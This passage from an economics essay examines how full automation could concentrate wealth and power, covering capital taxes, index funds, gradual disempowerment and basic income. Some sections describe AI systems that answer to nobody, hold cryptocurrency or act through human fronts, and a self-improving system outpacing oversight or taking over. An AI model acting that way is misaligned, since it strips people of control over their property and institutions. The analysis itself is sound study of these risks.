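But people don't save at the same rate or earn the same return. For example, two fortunes might start out equal, with one growing by 8 per cent a year and the other by 12.

| Years | Fortune at 8% | Fortune at 12% | Slower fortune's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 41% |
| 30 | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| 60 | 101 | 898 | 10% |

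If two equal fortunes grow at 8 and 12 per cent a year, the owner of the slower one is ten times as rich after 30 years. Her share of the total has still fallen from a half to about a quarter, though nobody took anything from her. Different saving rates have the same effect. If both fortunes earn 12 per cent but one owner spends 4 per cent of hers each year, hers grows by only 8 per cent.

How long the gap lasts matters as much as its size. If it closes after ten years, the slower-growing fortune's share stops falling at 41 per cent. One would normally expect a four-point gap to close, because other investors notice a deal that pays 12 per cent, put money into similar deals and drive the return down.

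Trammell and Patel doubt, for two main reasons, that competition will fully equalise returns between large and small investors. The first is that good investment research costs about the same whether one invests a million or a billion, so large funds can afford more of it. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, and that returns rose with endowment size. The second is that young companies often grow fastest while still private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent by the time of the essay. Economists mostly attribute the rise to the growing importance of secret technology, which loses value when a company publishes the details. Outsiders can't value it, but large investors can examine it privately.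 As wealth concentrates, companies also have less reason to go public, since the small investors they would reach have little money to offer.

AI could also narrow the gap by making secret technology easier to value or small savings cheaper to pool. The authors call this a race between financial technology and the trends above, and they doubt that the gap will vanish. Part of any gap also compensates investors for risk. They say readers who want to catch up with the very rich should take unusually large investment risks, though most who try will go bust.

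Slow economic growth has also limited how long a fortune can compound at a high rate. If total wealth grows by 3 per cent a year, a fortune that starts as one thousandth of it and grows by 12 per cent a year will equal all wealth after about 82 years. No family has achieved this, because heirs eventually squander the money or a foundation spends it. Under full automation, the whole economy might grow by 12 per cent or more, so a fortune could compound at that rate for much longer before reaching the limit. Trammell and Patel also expect the rich to get better at preventing heirs from spending, through family trusts and through AI systems, which may be easier than people to bind to a fixed policy.

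Some rich people may keep saving without being bound to. In the 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell said that a few people never seem to have enough capital, because they want influence, want to settle other star systems or simply like accumulating. If they save more than everyone else and live long enough, they end up owning most of the economy, even if they are rare. Imas answered that most tycoons accumulate for status and then spend, often on libraries, but he granted that a handful of exceptions might be enough to concentrate ownership this way.

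### The case for a tax on capital

In Trammell and Patel's argument, nothing inside the economy then reverses the concentration of wealth. Rising wages no longer do, and new fortunes stop replacing old ones once the entrepreneurs are AI systems that somebody already owns. The two conclude that a global and steeply progressive tax on capital, or at least on capital income, is "essentially the only way" to keep inequality from becoming extreme. When a reader objected that governments could tax consumption instead, they added that this would even out after-tax incomes but still let wealth concentrate.

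They accept that the tax would slow growth, since growth in such an economy comes from saving. The tax would also have to be international, because investors could otherwise put their earnings into countries with lower taxes. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If he puts all his earnings into the other country, at an interest rate of 5 per cent it takes about a decade for him to have twice as much capital there as in the country that raised its tax. At 100 per cent, it takes a year at most.

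### Albrecht on the labour share and the tax

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income to 70 or even 80 per cent, but disputes that it will reach 100. For labour's share to vanish, either machines and people must become perfect substitutes, which he takes to mean that work is worthless, or capital must keep growing without limit, so that income from it dwarfs wages that are still positive.

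Capital can grow without limit only if one more machine always earns more than savers require, however many machines already exist. Savers require perhaps 3 to 5 per cent a year for waiting, plus enough to cover the value the machine loses. An AI chip loses value fast because next year's chip is better. Albrecht puts the required return at about 33 per cent for a loss of 30 per cent a year. If the return on one more machine ever falls below the required return, even in the distant future, accumulation stops at that point and workers keep some share of income.

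Albrecht treats perfect substitutes too quickly, since workers still earn a positive wage in Restrepo's model even though compute can replace all of their work. His point about depreciation is better, but it is weaker than it looks. Chips lose value partly because new ones deliver more computing per dollar, so the same savings also buy more computing each year. Albrecht himself lists cheaper machines among the factors that would lower the hurdle.

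Whether capital's share of income stops at 80 per cent or reaches 100 makes a large difference to ordinary people. Suppose that American households receive capital income in proportion to the capital they own today, and that everyone earns the same wage, which overstates what poorer households earn. When capital receives 35 per cent of income, the bottom half of households gets 33 per cent of the total. At a capital share of 80 per cent, it gets 11 per cent, nearly all of it from wages, and at 100 per cent it gets 1 per cent.

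The day after Albrecht's reply, Trammell and Patel added a note defining full automation, though they named no critic in it. Machines must be able to produce every good and service, or a close substitute, and capital must be abundant. People may still work, and their wages "may even be very high". Labour doesn't have to be worthless under this definition, so their case depends on capital growing without limit. In another note that week, Trammell acknowledged that new goods might slow or even block the acceleration of growth, though he thought a permanent block unlikely.

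Albrecht's second objection is that workers would end up paying the tax. Suppose savers insist on 4 per cent after tax, and governments take half of all income from capital. A machine must then earn 8 per cent before anyone will build it. Owners let their stock of machines run down until the remaining ones are scarce enough to earn 8 per cent. The owners still get their 4 per cent, but workers earn less because they have fewer machines to work with. An international agreement would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but they could still spend their money instead of saving it.

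In this extreme case, workers end up worse off even if they receive the revenue, because the tax raises less than they lose in wages. The less savers react to the tax, the better it works for workers, and nobody knows how the very rich would react. People who accumulate for its own sake, as Trammell describes, might keep saving regardless. Albrecht is also mainly concerned with the decades when most people still live on wages, whereas Trammell and Patel designed their tax for a time when hardly anyone earns much from work. A capital tax could therefore harm workers in the earlier period and be their best protection in the later one.

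### Does it matter who owns the robots?

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson doubts that ownership would matter much. If robots can do every job, he reasons, they can supply everyone with food, clothing and any service they like, so he asks why people should mind that someone else owns the robots. He suspects the real worry is envy. People judge their lives by comparison, he says, and social media has already made them feel poorer while they became richer. But if envy survives into an age of abundance, he argues, so will people's desire for one another's company and work, which he expects to create jobs.

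Capable robots don't guarantee abundance. A robot that could build the toy-maker a house will do so only if she can pay for it or if the robot's owner or a government provides it for her. Thompson, however, doubts that today's property law would survive in such a world. Envy is a minor part of what Trammell and Patel fear. They write that concentrated ownership brings concentrated political and military power, so they want to spread capital itself and not merely income. Thompson is hedging too, and mentions in a footnote that he encourages his daughter to pursue art while also working hard to build up capital for her.

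### Is an index fund enough?

An index fund holds a small piece of every large listed company. If such funds grew as fast as the economy, someone who owned one and spent little from it would keep her share of the total. Trammell took a milder line in the interview with Patel than in their essay, saying it was "already not that hard" to invest in the whole economy because privately held companies make up well under 20 per cent of the value of American companies, leaving out tiny ones. He added that OpenAI and Anthropic looked likely to list their shares before long, and that AI might reduce the cost of the disclosures that deter companies from listing. Patel was less sure, and thought anyone might have been able to own a piece of nearly everything only for a short period, from the invention of index funds until about five years ago.

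Even a small private sector can greatly reduce outsiders' share of corporate capital. Suppose the private 19 per cent of that capital grows by 12 per cent a year and the public 81 per cent by 8 per cent. An investor who can buy only the public part and reinvests everything has 73 per cent of her original share of the total after 30 years and 40 per cent after 60. The four-point gap is an assumption, and nobody has shown that one this large would last. She also benefits whenever a private company lists its shares, because she can then own part of its later growth.

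An index fund can preserve only a stake that someone already has, and 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares at all in 2022. Poor countries are in a similar position. They have been catching up with rich ones for about 75 years by bringing modern equipment to workers who were short of it. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or end when workers are no longer needed, leaving incomes roughly in proportion to the capital each country starts with. Natural resources won't help most poor countries, since payments for resources make up only about 5 per cent of world income. In the interview, Trammell advised such countries to start investing in the AI economy now, because he thought returns would be so high that even small savings could pay for a lot of consumption later.

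Beren, a blogger on AI, argues that human owners as a group would fall behind even if they all started rich. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocracies owned most of the capital and ran the government, and they could afford the large investments that new industries needed. Within one or two centuries they had little power or economic importance, in many countries without violence. Most of the growth went to new firms in new industries, which often started with a small loan and paid for their expansion out of profits, so outsiders had little chance to buy in. Beren expects the same of the AI economy, where an index of established companies would miss most of the growth, as would a startup fund that can't invest in the best startups.

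Beren acknowledges that the aristocrats could have kept up if they had sold land and invested the money across railways and steelworks, but the parallel is weaker because they had no index funds. Beren's other argument doesn't depend on the parallel. If some of the new value always leaks to newcomers, in this case autonomous AI systems with their own money, the original owners' share shrinks with every round of growth. With a leak of 1 per cent, Beren's example, the loss would be slow, and the original owners would still hold half of everything after 69 rounds. If they lost half their share in each round, they would hold less than 1 per cent after seven. Beren thinks incumbents today capture less than half of new value. The outcome therefore depends on the size of the leak, and no one has measured it for AI systems, which can't legally own anything today.

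The law could keep AI capital under human ownership. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company that AI systems would run and identifiable people would have to own. The company could hold property and compute, sign contracts and be sued. The proposal is meant to make AI systems accountable, but it would also make people the legal owners of the profits. It would do less about another of Beren's worries, that shareholders rarely control what managers do. Shareholders with small stakes in many companies lack the time and knowledge to supervise managers, and they would be at a much greater disadvantage against managers who think faster than they do.

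Beren still expects nearly everyone to live better than today, even as the human share of the economy shrinks towards zero.

### Money without talent

Beren's history is about newcomers who beat the rich. There is good reason to think AI would make this harder. It is surprisingly hard to buy results with money today, because results depend on talented people. Talent is scarce, investors who lack it in a field struggle to recognise it in others, and talented people often care more about their own mission than about pay. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before SpaceX existed and gave it far more money than SpaceX had for most of its history, but SpaceX left it far behind.

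A company can copy an AI engineer as many times as it can pay for the compute. It doesn't need to offer the copies a project they believe in, or find a rare person before its rivals do. An investment fund could have AI systems start hundreds of companies without looking for a single founder. The rich would then get much more for their money, and people who have only talent would lose their main way of becoming rich or influential. For now, AI helps a toy-maker make up for a lack of money, but that help will be less likely to make the toy-maker rich once anyone with more capital can run a thousand copies of the same AI designer.

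The landed gentry may be a poor guide to the fate of today's billionaires. The gentry lost out to inventive people with little money, whereas under full automation the rich would be able to buy invention. If AI systems can own property, though, they could be the newcomers who displace the billionaires, and Beren's argument applies again.

### How far AI labour follows wealth

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, puts the strength of this connection into a single number, λ (lambda). In his model, AI replaces all human workers on the day it arrives, and households divide the AI labour among themselves according to their wealth on that day. Each household's part is proportional to its wealth raised to the power λ. For two households, one of them three times as rich as the other, the formula gives:

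| λ | Poorer household's AI labour | Richer household's AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 10% | 90% |
| 4 | 1% | 99% |

When λ is 0, each household receives an AI worker that replaces its own labour, and nobody loses income. When λ is 1, it is as if everyone can buy into AI on equal terms, so each household's share is proportional to its wealth, and a household without wealth gets nothing. When λ is above 1, the rich get more than a proportional share, for instance because they can invest in private companies that others can't. The dispute over index funds is in effect about whether λ is near 1 or well above it. Maresca thinks it may be well above 1, but he chose his values to compare scenarios and did not estimate them.

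People who expect such a division have a reason to save now. With λ at 1, Maresca calculates one-year interest rates of 10 to 16 per cent before the AI arrives, compared with about 3 per cent when λ is 0. Households want to own capital because it will entitle them to AI labour. Anyone who lends money gives up that claim and wants high interest in return, even though the return on the extra machines keeps falling. The extra saving is largely futile, because when everyone saves more, nobody gets ahead and everyone consumes less in the meantime.

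These rates assume that every household shares the expectations of specialist forecasters, which Maresca acknowledges is unrealistic. The model also fixes the total amount of AI labour and divides it once. In a real economy, owners would keep building more, and the compounding in the earlier example would start from that initial division.

### Would one company own everything?

Compounding alone can concentrate wealth in a group, but not in a single owner. If ten equal fortunes grow by 12 per cent a year and all others grow more slowly, the ten pull further ahead of the others but stay equal to each other. One of the ten would need an advantage lasting decades to end up with nearly all the wealth. Trammell and Patel likewise expect nearly everything to end up with a class of people who start out rich, save a lot and take close to the amount of risk that makes wealth grow fastest in the long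 run.

AI would give its owners a lasting advantage if it were a natural monopoly, an industry in which one supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than several can. A company pays to train a model once, however many customers it has, which favours the largest supplier, but each additional customer adds to the compute needed to run the model, so running costs don't disappear as the company grows. In the interview with Patel, Imas argued that if open-weight models stay six to nine months behind the best closed ones, everyone gets the leader's current capabilities within a year. Patel replied that open models may not keep up if AI systems improve themselves, or if they learn on the job, since the most widely used model would then learn the most.

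Even a monopoly does not necessarily keep most of the gains. Imas compared electricity with social media. New York's electricity supplier has a monopoly, but most of the benefit goes to the people and businesses that use the power, and nobody thinks of the company as a great political force. Social media platforms, by contrast, kept the profits. Trammell and Patel note that most of the profits from new technologies have historically gone to people other than the developers. Railways, for example, mainly enriched those who could now ship goods cheaply.

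In one of their January additions, Trammell and Patel give an economic argument for concentration that goes beyond AI companies. If large investors do earn higher returns, it is efficient for everyone to hand their capital to a few of them in exchange for a proportional share of the returns. A single manager could then run everything on behalf of millions of owners. They mention a similar proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to merge the leading AI efforts into a few large publicly traded companies, or perhaps only one, regulated like utilities. Trammell told Patel that a company far ahead of its rivals could be safer, because it could slow down without losing its lead, and that it needn't make a few people fantastically rich if enough people owned its shares. If American households owned those shares in the same proportions as they own stocks today, the bottom half would receive about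 1 per cent of the dividends paid to households.

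## The argument that people cannot win against faster AI entities

A shareholder receives dividends only as long as whoever runs the company honours her shares. Suppose the toy-maker owns a small stake in an AI company whose systems think far faster than she does and are better at contract law than her lawyer. Some writers doubt that she could keep her stake, or anything else, for long.

Vitalik Buterin gave a short version of this argument in his late 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin shared Andreessen's general view of technology but wanted more caution with AI. He thought only a very powerful world government could stop every small group with a few graphics chips from building an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people, so somebody eventually would. He wrote that "no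 combination of humans using tools with their hands" could hold its own against such an AI. At that speed, an AI does 8,000 hours of thinking, about four years of full-time work, while its owner sleeps for eight hours.

Buterin's answer was to join people and computers more closely. Brain-computer interfaces, which pass signals directly between the brain and a machine, could shorten each exchange from seconds to milliseconds. Later steps would improve the brain through biology and eventually run human minds on computers. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin about the essay for the 80,000 Hours podcast, suspects that merging with AI is a vain hope.

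Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. AI entities think faster than people and cost less, and their operators can copy them at will.
2. A person who directs an AI slows it down.
3. Firms and states that keep the person in lose to those that don't.
4. The institutions that protect slower parties depend on firms and states needing people.

### Speed, copies and cost

A human expert needs years of training and can't work around the clock. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company can run copies of an AI system day and night and update them all far faster than a person learns a new skill.

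The argument can also be made for AI that is only slightly faster than people, rather than a thousand times faster. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) imagine an AI system in 2030 that does a junior employee's work only 20 per cent faster and 10 per cent better. It costs $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than the employee, so most employers would switch for the price alone.

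But glue on a wooden toy takes a night to dry however quickly the designer thinks, and every extra copy of a system uses scarce compute. A system with poor judgement also gains little by deciding sooner. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of scenarios in which people lose influence gradually, observes that these scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption seems reasonable for work done entirely on a computer, but it is much less clear when machines will repair a roof faster and more cheaply than people.

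### What a human step costs

Suppose designing a toy takes a person 100 hours. An AI system works 100 times faster, but the toy-maker must still spend five hours on tasks such as choosing between prototypes. The AI does the other 95 hours of work in 57 minutes, so the design takes just under six hours in total, about 17 times faster than before. Even an infinitely fast AI could not make the job more than 20 times faster, because her five hours would remain. A rival that has the AI do the whole job finishes in one hour, 100 times faster than a person working alone.

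Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If h is the share of the work that stays with a person and s is the speed of the AI relative to a person, then

speed-up of the whole job = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/s)

| Share left to a person | AI 100 times faster | AI 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 1% | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |
| None | 100 | 1,000 | None |

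The formula also shows how much Buterin's interface would help. If the toy-maker spends one of her five hours reading and typing and the other four thinking, a perfect interface would save the one hour and make the job about 20 times faster instead of 17. To save the other four, she would have to think faster, which probably means running her mind on a computer. She could then keep up, but she would be close to an AI entity herself, and her speed would depend on how much compute she could pay for.

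A person who is six times slower than a rival loses when the first to finish takes everything. For example, a criminal's agent may be looking for a hole in her shop's software while her own agent waits for her to approve the repair. She also loses in contests with many quick rounds, such as high-frequency trading, because the rival completes almost six rounds for each of hers. But if a customer wants designs by Friday, finishing them in six hours is as good as finishing in one. Lawsuits are often like this, since courts tend to give both sides weeks to reply.

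A human step can also be worth the delay. Suppose her five hours are worth $100 and the wait costs another $50 in sales. If she catches a $10,000 mistake in one design out of 50, her checking saves $200 per design on average, which is more than the $150 it costs. Once the AI makes that mistake in only one design out of 500, her checking saves $20 and still costs $150. This assumes that she does catch the mistakes, which experiments on human-AI teams have tested. So human checking is worth most where errors are expensive and hard to undo, and it becomes less valuable as AI becomes more reliable.

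She could avoid being the bottleneck in two ways. Six people could each check a different design at the same time, and the business would finish about one an hour, although each design would still take six hours and she would have six salaries to pay. Or she could set only the AI's goals. If that were a thousandth of the work and the AI were 100 times faster than she is, her part would reduce its speed by 9 per cent. But she would spend only six minutes on a job that used to take 100 hours, and she would know very little about what the AI had done. The premise that people slow AI down is therefore much less true of setting goals or owning the system than of close supervision.

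### Pressure to remove people

Drago and Laine describe how competition might remove people from a large firm, which they picture as a pyramid with many junior employees and few senior ones. In their account, once AI agents can do entry-level work, most firms first hire fewer juniors, then none, and lay off those who remain after a recession or a bad quarter. Better systems then take over management from the bottom up, until only the top executives are left. At each stage, keeping people involved slows the system down and worsens its results, so firms that do so fall behind firms that don't. In the last stage, which Drago and Laine call their most speculative, some boards replace the executives too.

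Kulveit and colleagues describe two more pressures on employers to replace people with AI. Governments tax human work and regulate it with minimum wages and safety standards, while employers face few equivalent costs for AI systems. And when people expect AI to take over a trade, fewer of them train for it, so employers have fewer skilled people to hire and more reason to use AI.

An AI company can't easily prevent this by designing its products to assist people. Futurism reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made this point about Zuckerberg's 2025 letter. If Meta gives everyone a personal superintelligence, business owners get one too, and they "will personally choose to automate others' work, if they can". An AI company that forbade this use would lose customers to one that allowed it.

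Laws that require a human decision might not help much either. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, questions the value of human approval when the approver doesn't understand the decision and knows that arguing or causing delay will probably cost them the job. An AI system could also find a person willing to act as its front. In thezvi's account, all of this can happen if AI systems just do what competing users ask, without disobeying, rebelling or conspiring.

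How fast the pressure works depends on the market. Drago and Laine expect regulation, unions, sceptical investors and a lack of strong competitors to slow it, and they think some professions will hold out longer because clients pay for prestige or personal contact. A firm that earns 20 per cent on its sales can also afford a human step that costs 5 per cent of sales, while a firm that barely breaks even can't.

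A deeper problem with the premise is that people trade because both sides expect to gain, so an economy is not a race with one winner. If the retailer becomes a hundred times more productive, the toy-maker may lose her customers, but she also gets cheaper goods from it. The retailer may still pay her for some work, because its compute has better uses, as in Restrepo's model. Countries have lived for centuries beside much more productive neighbours without collapsing.

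But trade guarantees only that each person doesn't expect to lose from her own bargains, and she can still lose from bargains between other people. If the retailer offers her landlord ten times her rent for the workshop, the retailer and the landlord both gain, but she has to leave. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same danger on a larger scale, in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford even necessities. This is the land problem from the wage models, and it can happen without anyone breaking a contract.

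### When firms and states stop needing people

The fourth premise, about institutions, is the main subject of Kulveit and colleagues' paper. They argue that economies and governments keep serving people for two reasons. People deliberately steer these institutions by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the institutions cannot function without people's work. Kulveit and colleagues consider this dependence on work more important than deliberate steering, and think it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

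In the economy, the dependence works through wages. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and workers receive about 60 per cent of GDP. A café serves its neighbours because they have money, and they have money mainly because some firm needs their work. If AI does the work instead, less money reaches households and firms earn more of their income from each other. Strikes and boycotts lose force because employers can do without the strikers and consumers have less spending to withhold. Firms also let AI choose suppliers and investments, since its decisions are faster and eventually better.

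The result might be what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably on dividends or state payments, but most production goes into vast computing projects whose purpose no person chose. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich by standard economic measures.

Governments depend on people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, police, officials and judges. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research that attributes public schooling and wider voting rights partly to the state's need for skilled workers and willing soldiers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to educate people. Rulers have to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated forces would remove that worry. If AI also drafts and interprets the laws, citizens may no longer be able to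 understand them. Elections could continue while having less and less effect on what governments do.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would move the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens would depend on the government for their living when it no longer depended on them for revenue, which would shift power from citizens to the government. Gradual disempowerment could still be quick, since one estimate that thezvi cites puts the whole process at five to ten years.

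Drago and Laine compare this future with oil-funded rentier states, which live on payments for a resource and not mainly on taxing their citizens' work. Such countries often grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, and Drago and Laine mainly blame incentives. A government that earns its money from oil needs only enough schools and roads to get the oil to port, and any more would earn it nothing. They call the AI equivalent the intelligence curse and expect it to be worse, because oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and because an oil state still needs people for its army and administration.

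Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies grew to provide shares like oil's in those two countries, they would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

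Drago and Laine's own examples show that oil money doesn't determine how a government treats its people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, public services grew quickly, and child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, a small circle kept the money, most people stayed very poor, and infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Norway, which saved its oil income in a public fund worth over $300,000 per citizen, was already a stable democracy with capable officials when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study in which countries that were fairly democratic before finding oil escaped the political damage that most others suffered.

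Norway's experience is encouraging for democracies that become rich from AI, but Oman's is less so. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think rulers in oil states choose policies according to the threats they see to their power. If that is why Oman built hospitals, a ruler with an automated army would have less reason to build them.

Even thezvi, who thinks Kulveit and colleagues understate their case, doubts that taxes are the crucial link. Many citizens of democracies pay no income tax and still vote. Pensioners are probably the best example against the premise, because in most rich countries they do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them and fear their votes. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, under governments that need those workers. According to thezvi, people's ability to refuse to work or to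 rebel protects them, and AI weakens both threats.

### A self-improving AI with most of the intelligence

Slower AI developers would also risk falling behind. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratio of power between any two of them stays the same, but if growth speeds up, a small lead becomes a large one. Suppose two developers follow the same path, one of them six months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable after a year and nearly five times as capable ten and a half months later. In Buterin's worst case, a single discovery puts one developer so far ahead that it finds all the remaining improvements first and takes over everything.

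Zuckerberg raises a similar difficulty in his 2026 essay for Meta. Once AI can improve itself, a laboratory will fall behind unless it gives the AI substantial compute to do so. Such a system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of electricity. It could then have more effective compute than everyone else combined while running on only about 1 per cent of the world's machines.

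He considers whether several self-improving systems might keep each other in check, but sees no reason to count on them being benevolent. He argues that people must therefore direct "the significant majority of intelligence", so he wants Meta and like-minded companies to devote most of their compute to people's goals, leaving enough to keep self-improvement competitive.

He wants people to direct most of the intelligence, but the companies would promise them only most of the compute. Suppose people's agents get 80 per cent of the compute and the self-improving system gets 20. If that system is 100 times as efficient, it has 96 per cent of the effective compute. People keep the majority only if the system is less than four times as efficient as their agents. If efficiency doubled every month, their agents would have to receive each improvement within two months.

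Zuckerberg writes that AI companies copy each other's innovations within months, which might be fast enough. But he also writes that a lead of even two months is extremely valuable, which gives every company a reason to hold improvements back. His proposal could work if progress came in small steps and laboratories passed improvements on to the public almost immediately, but he offers no way to make them share that quickly. By his own account, a laboratory that gave more of its compute to self-improvement would also pull ahead of those that kept to the agreed share. He says laboratories should watch self-improving systems closely and coordinate if they see harmful behaviour, but by then one system might already be ahead of all the others.

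### Property and the law

A common reply to the whole argument is that AI's speed doesn't matter if people own it. According to thezvi, the economist Tyler Cowen assumed in his response to Kulveit and colleagues that every AI system would have a human owner who controlled it. Most shareholders already know little about what their companies do from day to day, and they still receive the profits. The toy-maker can likewise own part of a large firm, even though its design department would outcompete her.

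In thezvi's view, many people will deliberately set up AI systems that answer to nobody, because such systems perform better. These systems would not need legal rights to control wealth, since they could hold cryptocurrency or use a willing person's bank account. But if only a company with human owners could buy land or enforce a contract, as Arbel and colleagues propose, an AI system without such a company would still be shut out of much of the economy.

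Some critics of Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would keep control as long as three conditions hold. AI systems must be honest enough that their owners can find out what they are doing. Powerful countries must not give AI systems strong property rights until they are confident that the systems' aims fit with human values. And states must avoid an all-out global war. Under these conditions, owners could redirect a system whose results they disliked, and if a state built data centres while its citizens went hungry, a politician could win an election by promising to stop it. The critics therefore doubt that shareholders would lose their purchasing power. They think it more likely that a few people will end up with most of the power than that no human will.

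One of the paper's authors replied that companies can do great harm without lying, and that competition will give AI systems control in practice whatever the law says. A chief executive who sees that her company is doing damage can stop it, but if every company is doing the same thing to survive, stopping one changes little. This is a good answer on who makes the decisions, but it leaves out how owners would lose their income. The critics' alternative may not be much better for the toy-maker, since she would probably not be among the few people with most of the power.

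There are good reasons to expect property rights to last. The largest owners of AI rely on the same courts as small shareholders, and seizing small holdings might make their own less secure. Honouring everyone's claims would also become cheap. In the last row of the table for Restrepo's model, wages are only 1 per cent of output. Existing law also often protects slow or inexperienced parties. Shoppers in many countries can cancel an online order within a set period, and tenants are entitled to notice.

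But governments have often seized the property of one group while protecting everyone else's. Paying people their 1 per cent of the income would cost little, but they would also have little with which to defend their claim. Several jurisdictions might compete for AI companies by dropping rules that slow the companies down.

Children may be the closest existing example of owners who cannot defend their property themselves. A six-year-old can inherit a house and keep it, although any adult could outwit her, because other adults enforce the law on her behalf. By analogy, people would need capable AI systems that act for them. A trustworthy agent could deal with the retailer's agents at full speed while the toy-maker slept. Kulveit and colleagues include such delegates among their own proposals.

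If the law is on the toy-maker's side and most other agents respect it, her agent only has to notice a breach and prove it, not defeat every other system. It would still have less compute than the retailer's agent, and thezvi expects such delegates to exist but the underlying problem to remain. If they are trustworthy, though, they are a better defence than human supervision, which becomes more of a handicap as AI gets faster.

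### Losing the competition and losing the gains

If the retailer's agents do put the toy-maker out of business, she loses most of her pay. But if she owns shares or receives a state payment, she can still buy the medicines and appliances that AI has made cheap, and she may live better than when she had the shop. Many heirs already live well on companies they couldn't run. Thinking more slowly than AI isn't enough to make her lose these gains too. She would lose them only if someone stopped honouring her claim to the shares or payment, or if the price of something she needs rose beyond her income.

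Influence is different, because people who are outmatched in a planning dispute or an election campaign have less say, and no dividend makes up for that. The argument from speed is therefore most convincing about influence, fairly convincing about pay, and weakest about cheaper and better products. The timing of people's claims also matters. Norway, for example, was a democracy before it had oil money to divide. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that people's power comes largely from their work, people can bargain for a share of AI's income more easily while firms and states still need them.

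## Models of taxes and shared ownership

If people want to bargain for a share of AI's income while firms and states still need them, they have to decide what to ask for. A government could tax the owners of AI and pay the toy-maker some of the revenue, or it could make her one of the owners. Existing taxes would not be much help with the first. About three quarters of American federal revenue comes from taxes on work, according to Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy* (2026), so revenue would shrink just when more people needed support. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's economic advisory council.)

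### Taxes on spending and taxes on machines

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, divide the transition into two stages. In the first, machines do more and more of the work, but people still consume most of what the machines produce. At this stage, they propose shifting taxes from wages to spending. A permanent 25 per cent tax on everything people buy has the same effect as a 20 per cent tax on wages plus a single 20 per cent levy on the wealth people already have, so it also taxes a shareholder who has never worked. It does not reduce the return on saving, because spending is taxed at the same rate next year as today. A yearly tax on capital income does reduce that return, so people build fewer machines.

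They make an exception for rents, the returns above the minimum needed to attract investment. If a data centre earns 20 per cent and investors would have built it for 8 per cent, the government could in principle take nearly all of the other 12 percentage points without stopping the project. In practice, it is hard to tell a rent from good luck or a reward for risk.

Korinek and Lockwood sort proposed AI taxes in the same way. They support taxing the tokens the toy-maker uses in a private chatbot, which is a tax on spending. They would exempt the agents that run her shop, because taxing them would make toys more expensive to produce. They compare taxes on compute or robots, which are taxes on capital, to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

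A spending tax misses whatever owners reinvest. If people spend only a quarter of national income, a tax that takes 40 per cent of all spending raises 10 per cent of national income. The problem is extreme in Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, where an AI entity owns all the capital, spends some of it on its own purposes and reinvests the rest, and people live on what the government can tax away. Korinek and Lockwood compare the entity's capital to a growing tree. A large harvest feeds people now but leaves a smaller tree for later. In the simplest version, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 per cent, and applies to what the AI has left after its own spending. The best rate is about 11 per cent in an example where people care less about adding to an already large future income and the capital would otherwise grow by 20 per cent a year.

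With the 4 per cent tax, that capital would still grow by about 15 per cent a year, and so would people's consumption. People would become enormously richer, but their share would stay small and constant. This assumes that the government can make the AI pay the tax.

### Keeping a basic income from fading

A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) report that pilot schemes have generally had little effect on how much people work, but that no country has introduced a universal basic income permanently. They compare the main redistributive policies in one simple framework. They argue that once AI can do all essential thinking, its software can run on every available machine. Physical capital such as compute and robots would then become the scarce input, and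 its owners would end up with nearly all income, as Trammell and Patel also expect.

In a fast-growing economy, a payment of fixed size soon becomes small relative to output. If output doubles every ten years, a fixed basic income that starts at 10 per cent of output falls to 5 per cent after ten years and 2.5 per cent after twenty.

| Year | Output | Fixed basic income | Basic income tied to output |
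|---|---|---|---|
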